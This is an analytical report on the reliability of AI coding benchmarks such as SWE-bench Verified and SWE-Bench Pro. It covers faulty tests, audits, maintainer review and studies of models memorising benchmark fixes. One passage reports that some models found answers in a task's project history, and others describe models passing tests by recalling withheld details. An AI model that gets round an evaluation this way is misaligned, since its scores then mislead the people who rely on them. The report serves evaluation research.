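SWE-bench Verified came from a 2024 review of SWE-bench. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports that the engineers who screened the benchmark flagged 38.3% of the tasks they sampled for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept 500 tasks that were supposed to be free of serious problems.

In February 2026 OpenAI went back to those tasks because progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it wasn't clear whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or the tasks. OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

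- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow. They required one particular implementation and rejected others that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked behaviour that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One of the narrow tests comes from the code checker pylint, which includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's classes. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The gold patch does this with a new helper function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the test file imports it. A patch that does the same work in a function with a different name fails the task because the test file can't load.

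OpenAI's example of a test that is too wide comes from SymPy. Its developers had fixed three issues with one function in a single change. The task describes only one of them, a missing root of zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. Faulty tests make a task harder to pass, so they are overrepresented in a sample of tasks that a model often fails. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. However, o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can't have rejected many of its correct patches. Epoch AI gives a lower estimate of 5% to 10%, partly because maintainers had merged all the original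 changes. That is good evidence that the gold patches work, but little evidence that the tests accept other solutions.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July 2026 it published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro too. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and could run the tests and read nearby code to see whether a programmer could have worked out a missing detail. A researcher made the final decision on each task, and this review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions ask for a single space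 where the hidden test expects two.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and did not name a replacement. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models had found answers in a task's project history.

OpenAI's two reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480. In 247 of these, the main fault was in the grading software or the test environment. In 141, the tests required something the instructions never stated.

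### Scores above the ceiling

A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified and solved everything else would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was lower than that, but at least one model has since exceeded it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 458 of the 500 tasks across the two groups that Liu and Han tested. It therefore failed at most 42, so it must have passed at least 40 of the 82 flawed tasks. It had no network access, so it can't have looked the answers up.

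The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro needs an adjustment because some of its broken tasks have weak tests, which make a task easier to pass and so don't lower the ceiling. OpenAI reports that weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
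| Broken mainly because of weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Remaining broken tasks | 170 | 180 |
| Score of a model that fails only those | 76.7% | 75.4% |

The highest-scoring model at the time passed 587 tasks (80.3%), so it must have passed at least 26 of the 170 tasks, or at least 36 of the 180. The two reviews' totals differ by 49 tasks, but by only 10 excluding tasks with weak tests, so the reviews largely agree on how many tasks are unfairly hard.

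Some models pass tests that require unstated details because they remember those details. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. OpenAI also found that models could reproduce the gold patches for some tasks. A model could recall `edit_only` without having seen the benchmark, because Django's public release notes describe the change and many programmers who use Django today would know about it, but recalling it still gives the model information that the task was supposed to leave out.

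Models can also guess unstated requirements well, because an agent can read the whole codebase and see how the project words its error messages or orders its lists. *TestJack* (2026) distinguishes unstated requirements that a reader can infer from those that are ambiguous, and counts a requirement as ambiguous if most models skip it. It also warns that this rule can misclassify a clear requirement, since models may share the same misreading.

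Some of the flawed tasks, which OpenAI describes as "extremely difficult or impossible", may still be solvable. A test that rejects many correct solutions still accepts some, and a model may happen to write one of those. The ceiling would be strict only if the tests rejected every solution written without inside knowledge.

Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. Recall is the most likely explanation for arbitrary names such as `edit_only`, because little else would lead a model to choose them. For error messages and the order of results, good guessing seems at least as likely. On SWE-Bench Pro, neither recall nor guessing was reliable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a task to write a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The tests expected the name `Sample`, but the instructions gave no reason to remove the ending from `Sample.app`. No system solved the task until engineers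 added that requirement, and then all five that tried it succeeded. In a set of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every system had failed the same 18 before the repairs, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them.

### Requirements that tests enforce but tasks never state

Expert audits are expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to automate the search for tests that are too strict. They asked two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the task but haven't seen the tests or the gold patch. Each model then scored the task from 1 to 4 on whether every correct fix those developers might write would pass. A 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid results, such as an exact error message, and a 4 means they check how the code was written. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only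 if both models gave it at least a 3.

They first checked the method on 206 tasks with known answers. It flagged 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had faulted for overly strict tests, and 4% of the tasks that reviewers had approved and nearly all the top agents had solved. These were clear cases, and the method is probably less accurate on borderline ones.

Applied to the full benchmarks, it flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). In one of them, Django's date selector crashes if someone enters an enormous year. The only requirement in the issue is that the selector not crash, but the tests also require it to return exactly `0-0-0`, which the issue doesn't mention. A patch that returned the submitted values instead, as the selector already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

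The 30 best agents on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks were harder in general, but the gap in solve rates was more than 50 percentage points at every difficulty level. The 31% average also shows why the ceiling isn't a hard limit, since agents regularly pass tests that would reject some correct solutions.

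A low success rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests and regraded patches that had failed only the tests for the issue itself. The model could relax only requirements that the task left open, and it could decline if it thought the tests were fair. The loosened tests still had to reject the original faulty code and accept the gold patch, as well as patches that had passed before. As a control, the researchers repeated this with tasks that neither judge had flagged:

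| Tasks | Instructions to the model | Failed patches that now passed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Loosen if needed, with the judges' reasons | 61% of 2,186 |
| Flagged | Loosen if needed, without the reasons | 49% of 2,186 |
| Not flagged | Loosen if needed, without the reasons | 0% of 417 |
| Not flagged | Loosen one requirement in any case | 29% of 417 |

The last row shows that more patches pass looser tests even when the original tests were fair. Five tasks accounted for most of those passes, and in four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% must be wrong in the same way. The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that did not loosen those tests was also one of the two judges that had approved them.

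If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 points. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound. The gains would also change the rank of 28 of the 30 agents, but the agents' scores were already close together.

False failures may therefore lower scores on SWE-bench Verified by almost as much as the 11 to 15 points that SWE-ABS took off for false passes. The two corrections can't simply be added together, because they rest on different ideas of what a correct patch is. For example, the numeric password in SWE-ABS's Django test is the kind of unstated requirement that Aggarwal and Hu's judges treat as a fault in the test. Readers who expect programmers to anticipate unstated cases will think the reported scores are too high, while readers who hold programmers only to the written task may well think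 the scores are too low.

Benchmark makers can also keep the tests and add the missing requirements to the instructions. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, engineers did this in 119 tasks. They removed another 22, including tasks whose tests depended on details of how the gold patch was written, because describing those details would have given away the solution. To check the new instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve the task from the text alone. Claude Opus 5, working in Claude Code, then solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark. This suggests that most of the leading models' earlier failures came from faults in the tasks. Memorisation could also have contributed to the high score, because the gold patches were public before developers trained these models.

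Clearer instructions can also make a task easier than it was meant to be. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) gives an example from the automation tool Ansible, where the model must write a function to find a suitable language setting. The tests require the function to have a certain name, location and set of inputs. A fuller hint, thirteen times as long, also gives the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. On 131 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 69.5% when told only the names shared between the new code and its tests, an average of 1.2 per task. With 5 to 17 names per task, it solved 70.2% to 72.5%. That is one to four more tasks in a single run, so the extra names helped little, if at all.

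### Whether maintainers would merge code that passes

Even a well-made test checks only what a program does, but maintainers also want code that they can read and change later. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, and asked them to accept it or request changes as they normally would.

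The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches and accepted 68% of them, although the projects had already merged them all. METR took this as a measure of how much maintainers' opinions vary, and divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24 points below their benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

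The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 gold patches, which gives the 68% a margin of about 13 points either way. METR's stated margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap would still be substantial at either end of that range, at roughly 16 points if the true figure were 55% and 30 points if it were 81%, instead of 24.

METR also found that the models' merge scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their benchmark scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. There is therefore no good evidence that the gap is growing.

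METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) used much larger tasks, with human-written changes averaging more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks. METR staff examined 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each one.

METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. Three factors may explain why this looks so different from Aggarwal and Hu's results. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as about 18%. Aggarwal and Hu looked only at tasks with suspicious tests. Maintainers may also reject a correct patch because it is untidy.

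### A benchmark built around maintainers' standards

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark that tries to grade code the way a maintainer would. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent over 40 hours on each task. Software, rather than the maintainers, applies these criteria to the models' answers by running tests, checking how much of the codebase a patch changes, and using an AI model to judge code quality.

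A patch scores zero if it fails a criterion that the maintainer considers essential. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets. An AI model can adapt the tests to the names a patch uses, to avoid false failures like the one in pylint.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score in June 2026, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on those tasks. These low figures owe a lot to the choice of tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150, and these results can be used to work out approximate scores for the easier tasks:

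| Model | Hardest 50 | Middle 50 | Easiest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | about 55% | about 87% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | about 28% | about 79% |

The scores are also lower than the share of patches a maintainer would accept, because an acceptable patch can still lose points for style. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition reports this pass rate separately for a later version.

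Cognition says FrontierCode has 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro, although it applies this figure to false passes in one place and to all errors in another. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which reduces the risk of contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

### Unmergeable code may still be correct

The main objection to using these studies as evidence against benchmark scores is that reviewers can reject code that behaves correctly. In one FrontierCode task, the model has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings, and use it throughout a program. When a warning runs over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 prints the first line through the new function and the others directly. The output is exactly what the maintainer asked for. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these warnings would go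 there. The maintainer therefore made using the function for every line an essential criterion, and the patch scores zero. The maintainer has a good reason to reject the patch, but a passing test result would still be accurate about what the program does.

METR similarly notes that the models in its own study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review. It expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems with style and project conventions, and it does not claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code.

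Some of the rejected patches were wrong. METR's maintainers could reject a patch for poor code quality, for breaking other code, or for failing to resolve the issue properly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to resolve the issue or had bugs. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality.

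The studies of stronger tests suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches are wrong. If about half of passing patches are unmergeable, most of the unmergeable ones probably still do what the issue asked. This comparison is rough because the studies did not all use the same agents. METR's 24-point gap is useful for judging how much work remains after a model has finished. It is a poor estimate of how far false passes inflate the benchmark score, and it does not measure whether a model would do worse on new problems.

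### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. Each score would come with a description of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also give a separate score for any cleaner part of the benchmark.

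Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE without disclosing what the tasks were or how it had checked them.

There is a strong case for publishing audit verdicts task by task. OpenAI published the share of flawed tasks in its two audits but, as Ganhotra points out, not its verdicts on individual tasks. With those verdicts, anyone could count how many of the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified a model had passed. Without them, one can only calculate that Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least 40. Anyone could also check whether models released after the tasks became public do better on the flawed ones, which would help to separate recall from good guesses.

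If the unstated requirements were published, developers could train models on them, and those models would pass flawed tests more easily. An audit trail would also need to include the reviewers' definition of a fault, because reviewers of the same 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks found problems in 200, 249 or 480 of them, depending on who reviewed them and what they were looking for.

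## Direct evidence that models have memorised benchmark problems

A model can pass a task by remembering something the task was meant to leave out, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's `edit_only` parameter. Cases like this don't show how much memory adds to a score. To measure this, researchers need to know whether a problem was in the training data, whether the model can recall it, and whether recalling it changed the result. A model can't recall most of its training text, and when it does recall a solution, it might have solved the problem anyway.

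### Searching the training data

Outsiders can check what a model was trained on only if the data is public. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two public datasets for the reference solutions to HumanEval's 164 problems and to 500 problems from MBPP. The datasets were the Pile, which was used to train the Pythia and CodeGen-NL models, and the Stack, which was used to train StarCoderBase.

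Their program compared each solution with every stretch of training text of the same length. They then ran the 500 closest matches through a plagiarism detector for programming courses, which compares the structure of two programs and ignores variable names. A solution counted as seen if either comparison gave a perfect score.

By this measure, the Stack contained solutions to 18.9% of the HumanEval problems and 20.8% of the MBPP problems, although its makers had tried to filter out both benchmarks by matching text. The figures for the Pile were 12.2% and 3.6%. Some of these matches are coincidences. For an MBPP problem about counting the positive numbers in a list, the plagiarism tool gave a perfect score to a program that counts the numbers that are zero or below.

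StarCoderBase solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP problems with the closest matches in its training data, and 22% of the tenth with the most distant. Difficulty could explain much of that gap, because simple programs are both easier to write and more likely to have near-copies somewhere. Riddell and colleagues therefore looked at how CodeGen-NL, which had not trained on the Stack, did on the problems that StarCoderBase had seen:

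| Model | 104 MBPP problems with solutions in the Stack | Other 396 problems |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase (15.5 billion parameters) | 71.2% | 33.8% |
| CodeGen-NL (16 billion parameters) | 11.5% | about 22% |

CodeGen-NL did worse on the 104 problems that StarCoderBase had seen and it had not than on the rest, so those problems were not easy in general. This is strong evidence that exposure raised StarCoderBase's score. If StarCoderBase had done only as well on those problems as on the others, its overall score would have been 33.8% instead of 41.6%. HumanEval doesn't allow as good a comparison, because StarCoderBase had seen only 15 of its problems that CodeGen-NL had not.

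StarCoderBase failed some problems even though its training data contained ten or more similar solutions. One problem requires the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on, but the model added up every whole number below n.

### What models can recall

Most developers keep their training data secret, so researchers have to test models for memorisation by prompting them. They withhold the information a model would need to work out an answer and see whether it gives the correct answer anyway.

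In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and the text of an issue, without the code or a list of files, and asked which file needed changing. In another test, eight models saw the right file with the relevant functions removed, and had to write those functions knowing little more than their names. The researchers measured how many of the five-token sequences in each answer also appeared in the real function (tokens are words or parts of words).

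| Source of the issues | o3 named the right file | Same, excluding issues that mention file paths or imports | Overlap between Claude 4 Opus's functions and the real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Recent issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular projects | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

(The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest result for naming files in the other projects, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.)

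Naming the right file doesn't prove that a model remembers the fix. A programmer who has worked on Django for years could do it for many issues, and this would be a useful skill. The right file may also be harder to guess in the seven other projects, which include the very large PyTorch. Liang and colleagues don't report how many files these projects have.

Comparing old and recent issues from the same projects is more informative, because general knowledge of the project should help with both. o3 guessed the right file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and 59% of the recent ones. But engineers had screened the Verified issues for clarity, and a clear issue makes the file easier to guess. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 10 when the recent issues are compared with SWE-bench tasks that had not passed this screening.

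In the function-writing test, Claude 4 Opus's answers overlapped with the real code nearly twice as much on SWE-bench Verified as on recent issues, so it had probably seen many of the benchmark's functions. But the models' answers were only a few points closer to the repaired functions than to the faulty ones. The two versions often differ by just a line or two, so a model can reproduce most of a function without having memorised the fix.

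Liang and colleagues also showed models the lines just before a change and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers did not repeat the test on other projects, so it is unclear how often a model would match a short passage by guessing rather than from memory. Code is quite predictable, and *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) reports that models got 47% to 48% of five-token sequences right, on average, even in new projects. An older CodeGen model reached 82% on Defects4J, a long-established set of Java faults, which is much harder to explain without memorisation. Llama 3.1, which trained on far more data, showed no such peak.

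### OpenAI's memory test

OpenAI tested recall more aggressively in February 2026, when it reviewed SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each task. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get the same details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, and could change its approach after each answer. Another model rated how much specific information the tested model revealed, and the strongest cases were also checked for signs that GPT-5 had given away the answer.

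All three models could reproduce the gold patch or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many, and the examples it published vary in strength:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the ID of the Django task about line breaks in usernames. It wrote out the two changed lines correctly, with their line numbers. The ID consists of the project's name and a number, so the answer must have come from memory.
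- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted four lines of code from Astropy and the comment above them. But the gold patch deletes those lines. Claude had remembered the old code, which an agent attempting the task can read anyway, and the prompt had already mentioned that the fix was to stop an automatic conversion.
- **GPT-5.2** received a task ID and part of an issue's title, which said that Django shouldn't query the database when a username is missing. It named the right file and method, and recalled the two new lines: `if username is None or password is None:` followed by `return`.

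GPT-5.2 remembered the lines of the gold patch but put them in the wrong place, although OpenAI describes its answer as the exact gold patch. The gold patch puts the lines after a step that fills in a missing username from another field, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put them before that step, so its code would reject a valid login that supplied only the other field. GPT-5.2 did label its patch as approximate, and it might well have noticed the problem if it had had the file open.

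In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on these three tasks, five times each in separate sessions. For both Django tasks, all five patches were identical and passed the tests, although the model had not seen the code. For the Astropy task, the patches varied. This fits the distinction between remembering a fix and remembering old code, but the evidence is weak because the study covers only nine tasks, and a model may also write the same patch every time because a two-line fix is obvious.

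A test that starts by giving the model almost no information would better show how common recall is. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) comes close by revealing an issue piece by piece before the model sees any code.

Some newer models can recall much longer stretches of code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models build entire programs from a specification and compares the results with the public originals. For 13 of 186 programs, more than 75% of the twelve-token sequences in Claude Fable 5's code also appeared in the original, and the highest figure was 98%. Claude Sonnet 5 exceeded 75% on only one program. A large overlap was far from a guarantee that the program would pass its tests.

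### Training on benchmark questions on purpose

The clearest way to test whether exposure to benchmark problems raises a model's score is to control that exposure. In 2023 Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained models on reworded benchmark problems, including some from HumanEval, and showed that even a fairly small model could then score very highly. Opoku and Banahene's later experiment with arithmetic problems also found large gains. But deliberate training of this kind is more concentrated than ordinary training, where a benchmark problem is a tiny part of an enormous amount of text and the model may go on to train on trillions of other tokens.

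In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used a setup closer to ordinary training. They trained language models from scratch on text that had multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks scattered through it. Some questions appeared 4 times, some up to 144 times, and 10,000 others not at all. All the questions came from the same mixture of benchmarks, so the unseen ones served as a matched control.

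| Times each question appeared | Score with 124 million parameters | Score with 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 42.2% | 52.1% |
| 4 | 48.1% | 67.6% |
| 12 | 56.9% | 82.3% |
| 144 | 96.5% | 95.4% |

Four appearances of the benchmark problems in the training data were enough to raise the larger model's score by more than 15 points. These models had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the "Chinchilla" ratio after the model that popularised it. Many recent models train on at least ten times as many tokens per parameter.

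Further training shrank or erased the gain from seeing benchmark questions. When the smallest model saw the questions early on and then trained on five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text, the gain disappeared even for questions it had seen 144 times. Bordt and colleagues also added benchmark questions, four times each, to the training data of a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had gone, leaving about 2 points.

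*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found substantial forgetting, though it was not complete. After the same amount of further training, the gain from 144 appearances was smaller but still statistically significant.

These results make it doubtful that a few stray copies of a benchmark, seen early in training, would raise a modern model's score much. The question remains open for SWE-bench, because people copy code from its popular projects into many other repositories, so a model may see a fix throughout training. Bordt and colleagues found that questions spread across the whole of training had a stronger effect than questions concentrated near the end. A developer may also use code from the same projects in the last stages of training, which leaves the model little time to forget it. But a patch may need to appear many more times before it helps, because writing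 one takes much more memorisation than choosing between a few given answers.

### Scores after removing suspect tasks

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect on real leaderboards by removing the tasks whose fixes were probably in a model's training data. Their method relies on the fact that model developers usually collect a recent copy of each project, so any fix still present in that copy goes into the training data.

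The method has two stages:

1. The researchers check whether the model trained on the project. They find passages that recur in the project's code and contain a rare word, give the model the text leading up to that word, and see whether it supplies the word. If it does so much more often than it would for an unfamiliar project, they conclude that the project was in the training data.
2. They check whether the fix was still in the project's code on the date when the model's training data ends. A program looks for code similar to the gold patch. If the result is unclear, it puts the later code into the old version of the project and runs the task's tests.

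On three open models with public training data, the method identified 98% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks whose fixes were in the data and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others. The researchers then applied it to leaderboard results for SWE-bench Verified and for 128 Java tasks from Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark. Every closed model they tested appeared to have trained on all the projects. For most of the leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, only 174 of the 500 tasks remained.

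The scores of the ten leading agents fell by 5.2% to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.9% to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. Wu, He and colleagues conclude that contamination distorts Multi-SWE-bench more severely. But these are relative drops, and in percentage points the two largest are almost the same:

| Agent and benchmark | All tasks | Remaining tasks | Fall in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
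| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 352 of 500 (70.4%) | 108 of 174 (62.1%) | 8.3 | 11.8% |
| SWE-agent with Llama 4, Multi-SWE-bench | 20 of 128 (15.6%) | 4 of 58 (6.9%) | 8.7 | 55.9% |

The 55.9% also depends on very few tasks. At its original success rate, Llama 4 would have solved about nine of the remaining 58 tasks, but it solved four.

The largest relative drops on SWE-bench Verified were on hard tasks. All ten agents' scores fell by more than 20% on tasks that human annotators expected to take one to four hours. Wu, He and colleagues suggest that models rely more on memory as tasks become harder. That may be true, but only 25 of these tasks remained for most of the agents. TRAE, the top agent, fell from 45% to 36%, a difference of about two tasks, and no agent's score fell by more than three tasks. The agents also attempted nearly the same tasks, so their agreement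 adds little evidence.

### The remaining tasks may be harder

Removing tasks creates a selection problem. BenchChecker removes a task if its fix has survived in the project's code, so the tasks that remain are mostly those where developers later rewrote or deleted the fix. They may have rewritten the code because it was complicated or the fix was poor, and either would make the task harder even for a model that had never seen it.

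The remaining tasks are harder. Tasks expected to take one to four hours make up 14% of the 174, compared with 8% of SWE-bench Verified. Based on the published results, the ten leading agents' scores would have fallen by about 3 points on average if each agent had solved the remaining tasks at its usual rate for their level of difficulty. They actually fell by an average of 6.4 points. Memorisation, differences in difficulty within each level, and chance could account for the other 3.5 points or so. A score on 174 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points.

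The trend over time also fits poorly with memorisation as the main cause. When the suspect tasks were removed, Claude 4 Opus lost 8.9% of its score, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 17.6%. If memorisation were responsible for most of the fall, Claude 4 Opus should have lost more, because it had reproduced changed passages exactly far more often. Across the models tested, the drops shrank from about 40% for the oldest to between 5% and 15% for those released in 2025. Wu, He and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise better. A model that remembers a fix but could have written it anyway would not score lower on new tasks.

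On many tasks, exposure also made no visible difference. All ten leading agents solved 61 tasks whose fixes BenchChecker classed as unseen, and all ten failed 30 whose fixes it classed as seen. In 16 of those 30, the main problem was finding the right place to make the change. One Django task needed a one-line change to a function that returns the name of a time zone, but TRAE's agent rewrote a function in another file.

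BenchChecker can also miss exposure because it looks only for the code of a fix, not for discussions of the issue or release notes like those that mention `edit_only`. Some of the 174 tasks may therefore still be contaminated, in which case the fall understates the true effect.

### Developers' own checks

Some developers now look for memorisation before they publish a score. According to Ganhotra, Anthropic said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its memorisation screens had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. OpenAI found in February 2026 that recall was rarer and less detailed on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete gold patch. But in April it marked GPT-5.5's score on that benchmark with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

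Accounts differ on what Anthropic did with the flagged problems. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE Atlas* that the company left them out of its headline scores, whereas Ganhotra writes that the labs add footnotes to their headline numbers and keep reporting them.

A score without the flagged problems has the same weakness as BenchChecker's. A screen that flags patches closely resembling the gold patch will also flag easy tasks with only one sensible fix, and removing those lowers the score even of a model that has memorised nothing. One model's lead over another on the remaining problems is more informative, as long as the developer screened both models and removed the same problems for both.

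### Comparing successful patches with the originals

The makers of two newer benchmarks have checked whether successful agents were copying reference solutions. SWE Atlas, from the data company Scale AI, includes 70 tasks in which an agent reorganises code without changing what it does. The reference solutions come from public changes to real projects. For each patch that passed, Raghavendra and colleagues divided the number of added lines it shared with the reference solution by the number of distinct added lines in the two combined. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, where 1 would mean an exact copy.

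Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the agents were not copying whole patches, although they accept that this doesn't rule out contamination. However, a value of 0.51 means that two equally long patches share about two thirds of their lines, and an average could hide a few exact copies. Even so, independent solutions should overlap a good deal, because reorganising code often means moving existing lines. In the benchmark's test-writing tasks, where agents have much more freedom, the averages were only 0.08 to 0.11.

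Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *DDBench*, a benchmark of 60 past faults from distributed systems (programs that run across several machines). They compared all 204 successful patches from ten models with the original fixes. Of the 155 patches that their software could fully analyse and that shared at least one line with the original, only 5 contained the original fix, and another 38 used equivalent logic in different code. The researchers then read the 53 patches closest to the originals. Of these, 47 came from six faults, each with few natural ways to fix it.

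Comparing text alone can't show whether an agent memorised a fix, because an agent that remembers the idea may write it in new words, and one that has never seen the fix may write the same obvious line. Yan and colleagues therefore also checked whether models did better on faults they were more likely to have seen. Success was almost unrelated to a project's popularity (a correlation of 0.01), and models did only slightly worse on more recent fixes (−0.11). This is evidence against a large effect of memory on DDBench, but with at most 60 faults, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.25 to be distinguishable from chance.

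## HumanEval-style problems rewritten or made harder

Comparing code can show that a model has memorized a benchmark, but not how much of its score depends on memorization. Changing the problems gives a better estimate, because a model should still succeed if it can work out the solution, but fail if it has only memorized the original answer. However, it may also fail because the new version is harder or contains mistakes that the original did not.

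### One problem in four forms

One HumanEval problem asks for a function, `vowels_count`, that counts the vowels in a word. Capital letters count, and so does y, but only at the end of the word, so the right answer for `ACEDY` is 3. The table shows four ways to change the problem. The first two examples are inventions. The other two come from EvoEval, a set of rewritten HumanEval problems that Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) introduced in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*

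| Change | New version | Does the old solution still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Return how many letters of a word are vowels, treating y as a vowel only if it comes last. | Yes |
| New story | A speech app scores each word by its vowels, and y scores only at the end of a word. Write the scoring function. | Yes |
| Extra constraint | Count only the lowercase vowels. | No, `ACEDY` should now give 0 |
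| Building block | Return the vowels in the names of planets, sorted by the order of their orbits. | Only as one part of the answer |

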